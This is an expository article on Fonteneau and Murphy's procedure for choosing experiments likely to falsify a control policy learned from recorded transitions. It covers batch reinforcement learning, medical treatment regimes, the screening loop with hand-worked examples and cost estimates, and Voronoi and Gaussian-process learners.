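# Choosing experiments to falsify a control policy learned from recorded transitions

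## Policies learned from recorded transitions, and what counts against them

A control policy is a rule for what to do with a changing system at each moment, such as how hard a motor should push or how much steroid a patient in intensive care should receive today. Engineers usually derive such rules from equations that describe the system. Without reliable equations, an algorithm can compute a policy from records of how the system responded to earlier actions. These records are always incomplete, so it makes sense to run more experiments before relying on the policy, and to choose them carefully when they are expensive. One approach is to run the experiments most likely to show that the policy is wrong. Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues (2011) proposed a procedure based on this idea in *Active exploration by searching for experiments that falsify the computed control policy*. The group worked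 at the universities of Liège and Michigan, and much of its motivation came from medicine.

### States, actions and returns

The *state* x_t is the list of numbers that describes the system at time step t. For a car it might hold position and speed; for a patient, age, blood pressure and some laboratory values. The *action* u_t is what the controller does at that step. State and action together determine the next state through the *dynamics* f:

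x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)

Each step also yields a *reward* r_t = ρ(x_t, u_t), a number that measures how desirable the step was. The controller starts from an initial state x0 and acts for T steps, a span known as the *horizon*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along the way:

J = ρ(x0, u0) + ρ(x1, u1) + … + ρ(x_{T−1}, u_{T−1})

An optimal policy is one whose return no other policy exceeds. Fonteneau (2011), in *Contributions to Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, the doctoral thesis that collects the group's papers, poses the falsification problem for a system with continuous states, a finite list of actions, a known starting state and no randomness. The functions f and ρ are unknown. Trying every action sequence is impractical even in this simple case, because two actions and twenty steps already allow 2^20, or about a million, sequences. Most real systems are more complicated. Fonteneau,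 Murphy and colleagues (2012), in *Batch mode reinforcement learning based on the synthesis of artificial trajectories*, add a random disturbance to both functions and judge a policy by its average return over the disturbances.

The word "policy" can mean either a fixed action sequence (u0, …, u_{T−1}), which sets every action before the system starts, or a feedback policy h(t, x), which chooses each action based on the time and the state actually reached. If the system is deterministic and its dynamics are known, the best fixed sequence from x0 achieves as much reward as the best feedback policy, because every state can be computed in advance. Feedback has an advantage when there are random disturbances. Recht (2018) explains in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* that a controller that observes the state before each decision can keep correcting for their effects. Feedback also helps when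 the dynamics are misestimated, since a fixed sequence does not adjust after the system leaves its expected path.

The distinction also matters to a tester. Two fixed sequences are different if any of their T entries differ, but two feedback policies can disagree at states that neither ever reaches from x0, so the tester has to decide which disagreements count. The 2011 procedure uses fixed sequences, so the tester doesn't have to make this decision.

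A *transition* is a record (x, u, r, y) of a state, the action taken there, the reward received and the next state. A *batch* F_n is a set of n transitions. They need not form a continuous run, since each is a separate observation of f and ρ at one state-action pair. A *batch learner* is an algorithm that takes a batch and outputs a policy. The study of such algorithms is called batch-mode, or offline, reinforcement learning.

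### Why the learned policy is a hypothesis

Physicians who treat chronic illness often follow explicit rules for changing drugs and doses as the patient responds. Statisticians call a set of such rules a dynamic treatment regime. It is in effect a feedback policy, with the patient as the system and the treatment as the action. Fonteneau lists challenges in using batch learning to produce usable regimes. Medical applications call for performance guarantees that the algorithms usually lack, clinical data are noisy and incomplete, and the trials that generate the data ought to produce highly informative records, which depends on the choice of experiments.

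In *An experimental design for the development of adaptive treatment strategies*, Murphy (2004) works through a simplified case with two decisions, so the horizon is two. People dependent on alcohol finish an outpatient programme and then receive either medication with light counselling or cognitive behavioural therapy. Clinicians record how much they drink over the next two months. Responders go on to telephone monitoring, with or without counselling, while non-responders either switch to the other treatment or step up to both treatments plus a motivational programme. The return is the percentage of days abstinent over a year.

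In Murphy's illustrative figures, people who did not respond to medication average 20% abstinent days after the step-up and 17.5% after the switch. People who did not respond to therapy average 13.3% after the step-up and 15.8% after the switch. If the available records contain second treatments only for people who began on medication, a learner that extends their pattern to everyone will recommend the step-up to all non-responders, even though those who began on therapy do better, on average, with the switch. No amount of further data on people who began on medication would reveal this mistake. An informative experiment would test the second treatments on people who did not respond to therapy.

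The reversal comes from an unrecorded difference between patients. Murphy supposes that half the patients lead orderly lives and half chaotic ones, and that nobody records which. Therapy fails 10% of the orderly group and 50% of the chaotic group, so five in six of its non-responders live chaotically, and those people do badly on the step-up. Medication fails both groups equally often. Patients recorded as "non-responder" therefore differ on average, depending on which treatment they failed to respond to. A batch can have the same problem when the recorded state omits something that affects the outcome.

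The more ordinary kind of gap is distance from the recorded data. If states are continuous, a finite batch contains almost none of them, and the learner has to fill in the rest from nearby records. Fonteneau and colleagues measure this problem with the *k-dispersion* of a batch, which is the smallest radius such that every ball of that radius in the space of state-action pairs contains at least k recorded pairs. For k = 1, this is the distance from the worst-covered pair to its nearest record. The measure depends only on which state-action pairs were recorded, not on their outcomes. In a space of d continuous dimensions, halving the dispersion takes roughly 2^d times as many well-spread records.

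*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a steroid-dosing policy learned from the hospital records of 3,070 patients. The state consists of 17 clinical variables, each step lasts 24 hours, and the action is one of ten dose categories from zero to more than 400 mg. The basic reward is +1 for survival and −1 for death. Each patient contributes at most seven days, so the batch holds at most about 21,500 steps to cover 17 dimensions and ten doses. Clinicians rather than testers determined which combinations of state and dose those steps covered. The algorithm penalises actions that the data hardly contain, because the learner may overrate them and the policy may then select them.

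The policy's mean return, estimated from the records, is 1.94, against 1.84 for the clinicians. No patient in the study was treated according to the policy. The estimates also look inconsistent with the study's stated rewards. Of the 3,070 patients, 38.6% died, which gives recorded treatment a mean terminal reward of about 0.23. An alternative reward in the study adds at most 0.15 a day for improving organ function and blood sugar, or about 1.05 over a week. On either reward, the clinicians' actual average should be below 1.3. The estimate of 1.84 is therefore either on some other scale or too high, which makes the comparison with 1.94 doubtful too.

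Other medical studies also draw untested conclusions from large batches of records. According to *ABC'S of AI*, a 2025 study of more than 14,000 patients with septic shock projected that mortality would have been markedly lower (an odds ratio of 0.81) if a learned rule had decided when to start the drug vasopressin. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* restricts its learned prescriptions to intensities that clinicians had used, but still describes the policy as "hypothesis-generating". The restriction reduces guesswork but also excludes any better treatment that nobody has tried.

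A policy learned from records with good coverage still needs testing. Fonteneau and colleagues point out that even when a batch contains a complete optimal run from x0, a learner that fits smooth functions to the data may output a policy that performs worse than imitating that run. The candidate policy depends on both the records and how the learner generalises from them, and a flaw in either can make it worse.

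### Three senses of "falsified"

A new transition can count against a candidate policy in several ways, and the literature uses "falsify" for more than one of them.

The weakest sense is *revision*, in which the tester adds the new transition to the batch, runs the learner again, and gets a different policy. The title of the 2011 paper uses this sense, and the paper's procedure predicts which experiments will change the policy before they are run. Revision is easy to check because the tester only has to compare the two policies. But it is a fact about the learner and its data, and is only loosely related to how good the policy is.

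An experiment that changes the learned policy can make it worse. Suppose the system starts at x = 0, where action a earns 5 and action b earns 3. The learner values each action by its nearest record. Its record for a has a reward of 5, and its record for b, taken some way off, has a reward of 2, so it correctly chooses a. The tester then tries b at x = 0.1, where the reward is 6. That record is now the nearest one for b, so the learner switches to b and the return falls from 5 to 3. A revision can also be a switch between two policies with equal returns. Fonteneau leaves open the problem of finding the conditions under which a revision improves the policy.

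*Suboptimality* means that some other policy earns more than the candidate on the system itself. To prove it, the tester needs a number that the rival's return certainly reaches and the candidate's certainly does not. In a deterministic system, two complete runs from x0 are enough, one with each policy. With disturbances, one run of each settles little, so the tester has to compare averages over many runs. A single transition almost never proves suboptimality by itself, but it can complete a proof if the tester knows how quickly f and ρ can change between neighbouring points, because earlier records then constrain the returns of policies that nobody has run. *Sampling strategies for batch mode reinforcement learning* treats this aim separately from revision. One of its strategies looks for experiments likely to falsify the current hypothesis about the best policy, while the other uses bounds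 on returns to separate optimal from non-optimal policies.

Proof that a policy is suboptimal may not lead the learner to revise it. For example, the learner that ignores an optimal run in its own batch outputs the same policy, even though that run is evidence for a better one.

A *safety violation* is a run under the candidate policy that breaks a requirement the system must meet throughout, such as a speed limit or a ceiling on blood sugar. A dangerous state reached through an action the policy would never take is no evidence against the policy. Whether a run is a violation does not depend on its return. The sepsis study shows why a penalty in the reward is no substitute for a requirement. In the alternative reward, the blood-sugar term for levels above 180 mg/dL can change the total by at most 0.05 a day, while the difference between survival and death is 2. A policy that let blood sugar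 rise in exchange for a slightly better chance of survival could be optimal for that reward, but it would violate a hard limit of 180 mg/dL if a hospital had imposed one. A policy that never breaks the limit can still be a poor treatment.

Fonteneau and colleagues build some caution into the return itself. Their risk-sensitive return equals minus infinity when the probability of a total reward below a chosen level b exceeds a chosen tolerance c, and equals the ordinary expected return otherwise. A policy that exceeds the tolerance therefore ranks below any policy that stays within it. But b applies only to the total reward, so a run can enter a forbidden state, recover, and still finish above b.

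### What the tester can do, and how often

In the basic case, an *experiment* means running the real system once from a chosen state with a chosen action and recording the new transition. In Fonteneau's formulation, the tester can choose any state-action pair, and each counts as one transition. This assumption fits a simulator that can start from arbitrary settings and some laboratory rigs where an operator can put the apparatus into position by hand.

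If the tester can't start the system in the state of interest, they have to drive it there. Recht describes the usual arrangement in reinforcement learning, in which the experimenter submits a policy and a run length L and gets back a whole trajectory. Then m runs take mL steps. If a doubtful state typically arises at the fifteenth step, observing it once takes at least fifteen steps, and a disturbance may divert the system before it gets there. An experiment that seems to need few steps can therefore need more than any other on the list.

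Testers have even less control over states when the subjects are patients. They can put a person in the state "has failed two months of therapy" only by offering therapy and waiting to see whether it fails. They can, however, choose the next treatment for people who have reached a state. Murphy's proposal, the sequential multiple assignment randomised trial, does this by randomising each participant again at every decision point. STAR*D, a trial of treatments for depression, is one example. In Murphy's view, only ethics, science and feasibility should limit the options at each point. These trials are used to develop a treatment strategy, which a separate confirmatory trial then compares with standard care.

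Fitting a simulator to the records and experimenting on it does not escape these limits. *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) reviews attempts to do this for patients on heart pumps. In one study, on weaning, researchers fitted a model to data from 379 patients and estimated the learned policy's value entirely inside that model. Li and colleagues object that a simulator cannot be used to independently certify a policy optimised against it. The same objection applies to falsification. A fitted model can suggest where the policy might fail, but its outputs follow from the existing batch and the modeller's assumptions, so they add no new observation of f or ρ. A simulator counts as the real system only when the claim under test is about behaviour in that simulator.

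Whatever access the tester has to the system, the number of experiments is limited. Fonteneau writes the *experiment budget* as N_max, the largest number of transitions the batch may ever contain, and looks for the sampling strategy whose final batch brings the learner's return as close as possible to the optimum. The budget excludes computer time, so a strategy may screen thousands of imagined experiments before running a real one. Recht notes that "best" is ambiguous even when the costs are agreed, because one method may reach a given reward with the fewest samples while another reaches the highest reward with a fixed number. A tester who only wants to refute the policy has a third measure, the number of experiments needed to find the first falsifier. A strategy that does well on this measure may still produce a poor batch for learning a replacement policy.

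## The loop that predicts an outcome and then revises the policy

For each candidate experiment, the 2011 procedure predicts the result and runs the experiment only if that result would change the learned policy. This screening uses computing time, which does not count toward the experiment budget.

### One turn of the loop

The loop needs a batch learner and a *predictive model*, which is a model fitted to the batch that guesses the reward and next state for a state-action pair nobody has tried. It also needs a *trial cap* K_n, the largest number of candidates to screen before giving up (the original paper writes L_n). Starting from a batch F_n of n transitions, Fonteneau and colleagues proceed as follows:

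1. Run the learner on F_n. Its output is the candidate policy.
2. Draw a state-action pair (x, u) uniformly, that is, with equal probability over the whole state-action space.
3. Use the predictive model to guess the reward and next state at (x, u).
4. Add this predicted transition to a copy of F_n.
5. Run the learner again on the copy.
6. If the policy differs from the candidate, run the real experiment at (x, u), add the real transition to F_n, and return to step 1 with n + 1 transitions.
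7. If the policy is the same, discard the copy and return to step 2.
8. After K_n draws without a change of policy, draw one more pair uniformly, run the real experiment there whatever the model predicts, add the result to F_n, and return to step 1.

The steps repeat until the batch holds N_max transitions.

Only real outcomes enter the batch. The tester discards the copy from step 4 even when it changes the policy, because the copy serves only to select an experiment. If predictions stayed in the batch, the learner would treat them as observations, and the policy could change without a new experiment on the system. The predictive model would also start to base new predictions on old ones.

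A *predicted falsifier* is an experiment whose predicted outcome makes the learner output a different policy, and an *actual falsifier* is one whose real outcome does. Some experiments are both, but a predicted falsifier may leave the policy unchanged when it is run, and a random experiment from step 8 may change the policy even though the model predicted no change.

The loop accepts the first predicted falsifier it finds. It doesn't rank experiments, so one that would alter only the last of twenty actions counts as much as one that would alter all twenty. After a real outcome overturns the candidate policy, the loop continues with the new policy as the next hypothesis. A tester who only wants to refute one policy would have to stop the loop at the first actual falsifier.

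### The reasons for expecting it to work

Fonteneau bases the design on the intuitions that a transition which changes the learner's output may be particularly informative, and that for many problems the existing records are enough to build a predictive model without much trouble. He says that many studies and numerical experiments in optimal control support both, but he offers no proof, and at the end of the thesis he describes the strategy as "still empirical". In a later article, *Stratégies d’échantillonnage pour l’apprentissage par renforcement batch* (2013), Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues make the stronger claim that such a transition is very probably informative, again without a proof.

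Under the intuition about informativeness, a transition is informative only to the extent that it changes the policy. A transition that makes a reward estimate more precise but leaves the policy unchanged is therefore uninformative. This criterion is sensible if only the policy matters, but less so for a tester, who may also want to know that the policy has survived a serious attempt to overturn it.

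The intuition about the predictive model looks weaker, because a model fitted to a small batch is least reliable far from the records, where an untested policy is most likely to be wrong. But the loop doesn't need an accurate model. If the model wrongly predicts that the policy will fail, the loop uses one experiment, and the real outcome then corrects the model at that point. Passing over a pair that would have falsified the policy is more serious, because the batch contains no record that the loop drew it.

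### A turn worked by hand

Suppose that states lie between 0 and 1, there are two actions A and B, and the horizon is one step, so the policy is a single action taken at x0 = 0.5. The next state doesn't matter. The batch holds three records:

- action A at 0.5, reward 1
- action B at 0.3, reward 0
- action B at 0.9, reward 2

Both the learner and the predictive model give an untried pair the outcome of the nearest record with the same action. At 0.5, the learner has an exact record for A, worth 1. Its nearest record for B is at 0.3 and is worth 0, so the learner picks A.

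The table follows four possible draws through steps 3 to 6.

| Pair drawn | Predicted reward | Learner's value for B at 0.5 | Policy on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0.2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| B at 0.4 | 0 | 0 | A |
| B at 0.8 | 2 | 0 | A |
| B at 0.65 | 2 | 2 | B |

Only the last draw is a predicted falsifier. To change the policy, a draw of B must lie above 0.6, the midpoint between the two B records, or the model will predict a reward of 0. It must also lie within 0.2 of x0, or the record at 0.3 will still be the nearest one when the learner values B. Only states between 0.6 and 0.7 meet both conditions. They make up a tenth of the states, and half of all draws are of B, so 5% of uniform draws are predicted falsifiers. No draw of A can change the policy, because the learner already has an exact record for A at x0.

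The tester now runs B at 0.65 on the real system. If the reward is 2, as predicted, the new record becomes the nearest one for B and the learner switches to B, so the experiment has actually falsified the policy. If the reward is 0, the learner still values B at 0 and keeps choosing A.

The experiment with reward 0 still changes the next turn. The model now predicts a reward of 2 only for B above 0.775, halfway between 0.65 and 0.9. A new record affects the choice at x0 only if it lies between 0.35 and 0.65. No state satisfies both conditions, so no predicted falsifiers remain. The next turn will screen candidates up to the cap, find none, and run a random experiment.

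The switch to B may have made the policy worse. Every record is consistent with B earning 0.2 at 0.5 and its reward jumping to 2 only above 0.55. If so, the switch lowered the return from 1 to 0.2.

The loop may undo the damage on its next turn. The predicted falsifiers are now draws of B between 0.35 and 0.475, which make up 6.25% of uniform draws. The nearest record to these is the poor one at 0.3. If the tester runs B at 0.4 and gets a reward of 0.1, the new record becomes the nearest one for B at x0, and the learner goes back to A. This recovery depends on drawing such a pair in time.

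Trying B at exactly 0.5 would settle the matter for good. With a single step and no randomness, it would reveal what B earns there, and the tester could then compare the two true returns. Screening never selects this experiment because the model predicts the value the learner already gives to B at x0, which is 0 before the revision and 2 after it. Adding the predicted result to the copy therefore changes nothing. This happens here because the learner and the model share one rule, but it shows that the experiment most likely to change the policy, according to the model, can differ from the one that would teach the tester most.

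### How many candidates to screen

The loop finds predicted falsifiers by blind drawing, so it can fail to find one that exists. If a share p of all pairs are predicted falsifiers, each draw misses with probability 1 − p, and all K draws miss with probability

(1 − p)^K

In the example, p = 0.05. With three records and a cap of K_n = 2n, the loop can draw up to six times. All six draws miss with probability 0.95^6 = 0.735, in which case the loop runs a random experiment. That experiment has a 5% chance of being a predicted falsifier, so the overall chance of running one is about 30%, compared with 5% for uniform sampling without screening.

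A larger cap raises the chance of finding a predicted falsifier. Reaching a 95% chance takes 59 draws when p is 0.05, and roughly 3/p draws when p is small. But if there are no predicted falsifiers, as after the reward of 0 in the example, the loop makes every permitted draw without finding one. Fonteneau describes the choice of cap as a trade-off between these two effects. The tester can't determine the best cap in advance because p is unknown and changes with every new record.

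In their simulation, Fonteneau and colleagues set the cap to the number of actions times n, so it grows in proportion to the batch. With two actions, this is the K_n = 2n used above. The 2013 article gives a reason for a growing cap. As records accumulate, the authors expect the policy to approach the optimum and the model to become more accurate, so predicted changes should become rarer and harder to find.

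A cap on draws that grows in proportion to the number of records, n, is enough only if predicted falsifiers don't become rare too quickly. If p, the chance that a draw is a predicted falsifier, falls as 1/n, then with a cap of 2n the chance that every draw misses stays between 12% and 14% from ten records onwards. If p falls as 1/n², the cap is soon far too small. At 100 records p would be 0.0001, and 200 draws would all miss 98% of the time, so the loop would do little more than sample uniformly.

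### What the screening costs

Each draw requires one run of the learner. To grow a batch from 2 to 1,000 transitions, the loop runs 998 real experiments, and with K_n = 2n the screening takes at most

2 × (2 + 3 + … + 999) = 998,998

relearnings. That is an average of 1,001 for each real experiment. Step 1 adds one more run of the learner per turn, which is negligible by comparison.

The number of relearnings can be much lower, because a turn ends as soon as a draw succeeds. If 5% of pairs were predicted falsifiers throughout, the process would take just under 20,000 relearnings, or about twenty per experiment. The number approaches the maximum when predicted falsifiers are very rare. If there are none, the tester runs all 998,998 relearnings and ends up with 998 randomly chosen experiments, which uniform sampling would have supplied without screening.

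The time needed for a million relearnings depends on the learner. For the nearest-record learner in the 2011 simulation, Fonteneau gives the computing time as proportional to the number of records, the number of actions and the horizon. With two actions and twenty steps, the million relearnings require about 27 billion elementary updates, not counting the search for nearest records. A processor that performs between 100 million and a billion of these updates a second would finish in half a minute to five minutes.

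The saving in real experiments has to outweigh this cost. Suppose that uniform sampling needs N_u experiments to give a policy as good as the one the loop gives with N_f experiments and S relearnings. The loop is then cheaper if one real experiment costs more than

S / (N_u − N_f)

relearnings. Fonteneau estimates that uniform sampling needed about 10,000 transitions to match the loop's 1,000 on his simulated driving problem. Taking those figures and the maximum S, the threshold is 998,998 / 9,000, or about 111 relearnings per experiment. A different problem could give a very different threshold, and if the loop saved no experiments there would be no price at which it paid.

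Some simulators are slow enough to clear this threshold easily. *An Experimental Design Perspective on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mehta, Paria et al., 2021) gives the example of nuclear fusion research, where simulating 200 milliseconds of plasma behaviour can take up to an hour. At an hour per experiment, the loop would be worthwhile with any learner that runs in less than about 32 seconds. These simulators also let the tester choose the state and action freely, as the loop requires. Mehta and colleagues call this setting *transition-query reinforcement learning*. Where the tester has to drive the system to the chosen state first, the extra steps make the experiment longer.

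The loop is a poor choice when transitions are easy to generate. Older methods repeatedly sample a known system to divide its state space more finely where the policy needs it. Fonteneau notes that the loop would resemble these methods if it used exact outcomes instead of predictions, but he doubts that it would compete with them, because they are judged by total computing time as well as by the number of samples. With a fast simulator, an experimenter could run the 10,000 random transitions and skip the screening.

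Learners based on large neural networks increase the total computing time because each relearning takes longer. *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, for one benchmark, a training run that begins with recorded data and continues with new experience takes 5 to 7 hours on a single graphics card. At six hours each, 998,998 such runs would take one card about 680 years. *Occupancy Reward Shaping* (2026) reports a shorter time, about 7 milliseconds per iteration of policy training. If the policy needed 500,000 iterations, roughly the number the paper reports for two of its supporting models, each relearning would take about an hour and the full screening about 110 years.

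The draws within a turn are independent, so many cards could share the work, but the total computing would be the same. At six hours per relearning and a threshold of 111 relearnings, a single real experiment would have to be worth more than 660 hours of computing. Continuing to train the existing network for a few seconds after each prediction would take far less computing. But extra training shifts a network's policy slightly even without a new record, so a change in the output would no longer be enough to identify a falsifier.

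## The learner and the predictive model inside the loop

The loop can use any batch learner and any predictive model, and these choices determine which experiments it can select. Fonteneau recommends learners that don't assume a fixed formula for the system, such as nearest-neighbour or tree-based methods, because the tester knows the system only through the records. The 2011 simulation uses a nearest-neighbour method, Voronoi reinforcement learning, and takes its predictions from the same fitted model.

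### The Voronoi learner

The learner builds an approximate system from the batch and then solves the control problem for that system exactly. It divides the state-action space into n *Voronoi cells*, one per record. The cell of record l contains every pair (x, u) where u is the action in record l and x^l is the closest state to x among those recorded with u. Ties go to the record with the lower number. For every pair in the cell, the approximate system gives the recorded reward r^l and moves to the recorded next state y^l. The batch must contain at least one record for each action and no two records of the same state-action pair.

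"Nearest" depends on how the tester measures distance. If the state combines a position in metres with a speed in metres per second, measuring the position in centimetres instead moves the cell boundaries and can change the policy.

Let Q_k(l) be the most reward the approximate system can collect in k steps if the first step is in cell l, and let c(y, u) be the cell that contains the pair (y, u). With one step left, Q_1(l) = r^l. With more steps left,

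Q_k(l) = r^l + max over u of Q_{k−1}(c(y^l, u))

Fonteneau writes "arg max" where this formula has "max". This is a misprint, because arg max returns an action, but his step-by-step listing of the algorithm adds the value.

The learner uses dynamic programming to compute Q_1 for every cell, then Q_2, and so on up to Q_T. It then reads off the action sequence from x0, starting with the u that has the highest Q_T(c(x0, u)). The approximate system moves to the next state recorded for that cell, where the learner picks the action with the highest Q_{T−1}, and so on for T actions. Fonteneau also describes a feedback version, which looks up each action at the state the real system has reached.

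The backward pass runs in the linear time given in the previous section because the algorithm stores the cell of every pair (y^l, u) in a table at the start and then only looks up values.

Here is a two-step example with states between 0 and 1 and x0 = 0:

1. action A at 0, reward 0, next state 0.4
2. action B at 0, reward 1, next state 0
3. action B at 1, reward 3, next state 1

The two B cells meet at 0.5. With one step left, the three cells have values 0, 1 and 3. From cell 1 the system moves to 0.4, where the better action is B. The pair (0.4, B) lies in cell 2, so Q_2(1) = 0 + 1 = 1. From cell 2 the system stays at 0 and can take B again, so Q_2(2) = 1 + 1 = 2. The learner outputs the sequence (B, B).

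Fonteneau proves that the learner is *consistent*, meaning that the real return of its sequence converges to the optimum as the records fill the space. The proof requires f and ρ to be *Lipschitz continuous*, meaning that if the same action is taken in two states a distance d apart, the next states are at most L_f d apart and the rewards differ by at most L_ρ d. Let α be the largest distance from any state-action pair to the nearest record with the same action. The model's error is then at most L_f α for the next state and L_ρ α for the reward. As α goes to zero, the predicted return of every action sequence approaches its real return. There are finitely many sequences, so the real return of the one with the highest predicted return approaches the optimum.

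The theorem guarantees little for a batch of fixed size, because errors can grow along the run. If L_f is 1.5, an error in the first predicted state can be nearly 1,500 times as large by the last of twenty steps. The theorem also doesn't cover systems with discontinuous dynamics or rewards. The loop doesn't guarantee that α shrinks, since screening concentrates the experiments in some regions. The random experiments that follow a failed search can reach any region, but they shrink α to zero only if the loop runs them indefinitely.

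### How a copied outcome can change the policy

A prediction copied from the nearest record adds no information about the system, but it can still change the policy because the new point's cell covers states that belonged to other cells. Suppose the tester draws B at 0.6 in the two-step example. The nearest record of B is at 1, so the predicted reward is 3. On the copy of the batch, the new point's cell runs from 0.3 to 0.8. Between 0.5 and 0.8 it replaces part of cell 3, and the predicted outcome stays the same. Between 0.3 and 0.5 it replaces part of cell 2, and the predicted reward rises from 1 to 3. The state 0.4 is in this range, so A followed by B now has a predicted return of 3, and the learner switches from (B, B) to (A, B).

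Any draw of B between 0.5 and 0.8 has the same effect, so 15% of uniform draws are predicted falsifiers. The current policy never takes the model near these states. The loop can therefore select experiments on an alternative the learner has rejected, as well as on the path it has chosen.

With one state variable, a copied outcome can move the boundary between two records by at most a quarter of the gap between them. In the example, the boundary could move from 0.5 to just above 0.25. If A had led to 0.2, no copied outcome could have changed the policy, even if B actually earned 3 there.

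The backward pass looks up cells only at x0 and at the n recorded next states. A draw can therefore be a predicted falsifier only if its cell takes over at least one of these n + 1 states from a record other than the one the draw copied. A tester could check this condition first and rerun the learner only when it holds. The check requires n + 1 distance comparisons, while a backward pass with two actions and twenty steps requires about 40n updates.

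This kind of predicted revision shows that the policy depends on where the learner happened to place a boundary between two records. The real experiment then gives evidence about which record's outcome extends further.

### Why a Gaussian process predicts no revisions

With many other models, including the *Gaussian process*, the loop would have nothing to select. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. Engineers use these models for control. For example, *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) cites work on autonomous racing and on an unmanned quadrotor.

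Desautels, Krause and Burdick (2012), in *Parallelizing Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, describe a Gaussian process by a mean function, which they set to zero, and a *kernel* k(z, z′). The kernel specifies how strongly the values at two points vary together, and so how smooth the function is likely to be. Suppose a tester has observed values v at a set of points Z, with noise of variance σ². The function's value at any point z then has a normal distribution with

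mean μ(z) = k(z, Z) [K + σ²I]⁻¹ v

variance s²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, Z) [K + σ²I]⁻¹ k(Z, z)

where K holds the kernel values between the observed points and I is the identity matrix. To model a controlled system, z is a state-action pair, and the tester fits one process to the rewards and another to each coordinate of the next state. The learner can then plan as if the means were the true ρ and f.

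Chevalier and Ginsbourger (2012), in *Corrected Kriging update formulae for batch-sequential data assimilation*, show how the mean changes when new values arrive. ("Kriging" is the geostatistical name for this kind of prediction.) For a single new value v′ at z′, and with the noise term included, the update is

μ_new(z) = μ(z) + [c(z, z′) / (s²(z′) + σ²)] × (v′ − μ(z′))

where c(z, z′) is the covariance of the two function values given the existing data. The last factor is the observed value minus the predicted one. Chevalier and Ginsbourger derive the formula from the fact that the old mean must equal the average of all the new means that might result. The estimate in a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a system's state from noisy measurements, also moves by a multiple of this mismatch, as *Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2018) explains.

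When the loop adds a predicted transition to its copy of the batch, it sets v′ equal to μ(z′). The last factor in the update formula is then zero, so the mean stays the same everywhere. A learner that plans on the mean solves the same problem again and outputs the same policy, so it never predicts a revision, however wrong the policy is. The loop then amounts to uniform sampling with the maximum amount of screening. This result follows from the update formula and the definition of the loop. The 2011 paper does not include it, and the nearest-record learner used there avoids the problem.

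The same reasoning applies to any model fitted by least squares. If certain parameters minimise the sum of squared errors on the batch, a record that the model predicts exactly adds a term that is zero at those parameters and never negative, so they still minimise the sum. The same holds for a neural network trained to a minimum, apart from the slight shifts that extra training causes.

A Gaussian-process learner can still predict revisions if its policy also depends on the variance. Desautels and colleagues point out that the variance depends on where the observations are, not on their values. Their method for choosing several experiments at once uses this property to update the variance after each choice, and leaves the mean unchanged until the results arrive.

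Suppose a cautious learner scores each action by its mean reward minus one standard deviation. Action A has mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.1, and B has mean 1.2 and standard deviation 0.5, so A scores 0.9, B scores 0.7, and the learner prefers A. If an imagined trial of B reduces its standard deviation to 0.1 but leaves its mean unchanged, B scores 1.1 and the learner is predicted to switch because it is less uncertain about B.

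The mean can also change if the learner re-estimates the kernel's parameters after each record, because even a perfectly predicted value may shift the estimates towards a smoother function or a lower noise level. Refitting causes this change, so the change is weak evidence that the experiment would be informative.

### Predicting more than one outcome

The tester can avoid the problem simply by predicting with a different model from the one used for planning. For example, it could predict from the nearest record and plan with a Gaussian process. This still takes one relearning per draw, but a predicted revision may only reflect a disagreement between two ways of fitting the same data.

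Fonteneau suggests predicting a set of outcomes for each candidate experiment instead of a single best guess. The loop would then select the experiment if any predicted outcome changes the policy. A larger set is more likely to include an outcome close to the real one, so the loop misses fewer falsifiers, but it also selects more experiments that turn out to leave the policy unchanged. With ten outcomes per draw, growing the batch to 1,000 records could take up to about ten million relearnings, instead of about one million.

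If the tester knows L_f and L_ρ, they can exclude impossible outcomes. In their 2013 article, Fonteneau and colleagues call a transition (x, u, r, y) *compatible* with the batch if, for every record l with the same action,

|r − r^l| ≤ L_ρ ‖x − x^l‖ and ‖y − y^l‖ ≤ L_f ‖x − x^l‖

In the one-step example of the previous section, B earned 0 at 0.3 and 2 at 0.9, and the loop selected B at 0.65 because the nearest record gave a prediction of 2. If L_ρ is 5, the reward at 0.65 must lie between 0.75 and 1.75, so requiring compatible predictions rules out 2. It still allows rewards above 1, which would make the learner switch from A to B at x0 = 0.5. That switch couldn't improve the return, because the record at 0.3 limits B's reward at x0 to 1, which is what A earns there.

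The constants are also hard to know. The two B records show that L_ρ is at least 2/0.6, or about 3.3, but no finite batch gives an upper limit. If the tester's constant is too small, the set may exclude the real outcome and the loop may miss a falsifier. If it is very large, the set excludes almost nothing.

With a Gaussian process, the tester can instead draw random outcomes from the predicted distribution. These differ from the mean, so each one moves the model. The shift at z has a standard deviation of

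|c(z, z′)| / √(s²(z′) + σ²)

Suppose a one-step learner estimates that A's mean is 0.4 higher than B's, and an experiment with B would shift B's mean with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each sampled outcome has a 2.3% chance of reversing the learner's choice. The chance that at least one sample reverses it is 21% with ten samples and 90% with a hundred. Selecting an experiment whenever any sample changes the policy therefore becomes less selective as more samples are drawn. The share of samples that change the policy is a better measure because it estimates the probability of a revision, though its accuracy depends on the kernel and the assumed noise.

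An *ensemble* is a substitute that needs less computation when the model is a neural network. The tester trains several networks from different starting weights or on random resamples of the batch, plans with their average prediction, and treats each network's prediction as a possible outcome. All the networks need retraining after each real experiment, and they may all make the same mistake where records are scarce.

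### Hits, false alarms and misses

Comparing the prediction with the real outcome gives four cases.

| | Real outcome changes the policy | Real outcome leaves it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to change the policy | Hit | False alarm |
| Predicted to leave it unchanged | Miss | Correct pass |

If the predictions were exact and the learner always gave the same output for the same batch, there would be only hits and correct passes. But a hit doesn't require an exact prediction, since the real outcome may lead to a different new policy from the predicted one and still count.

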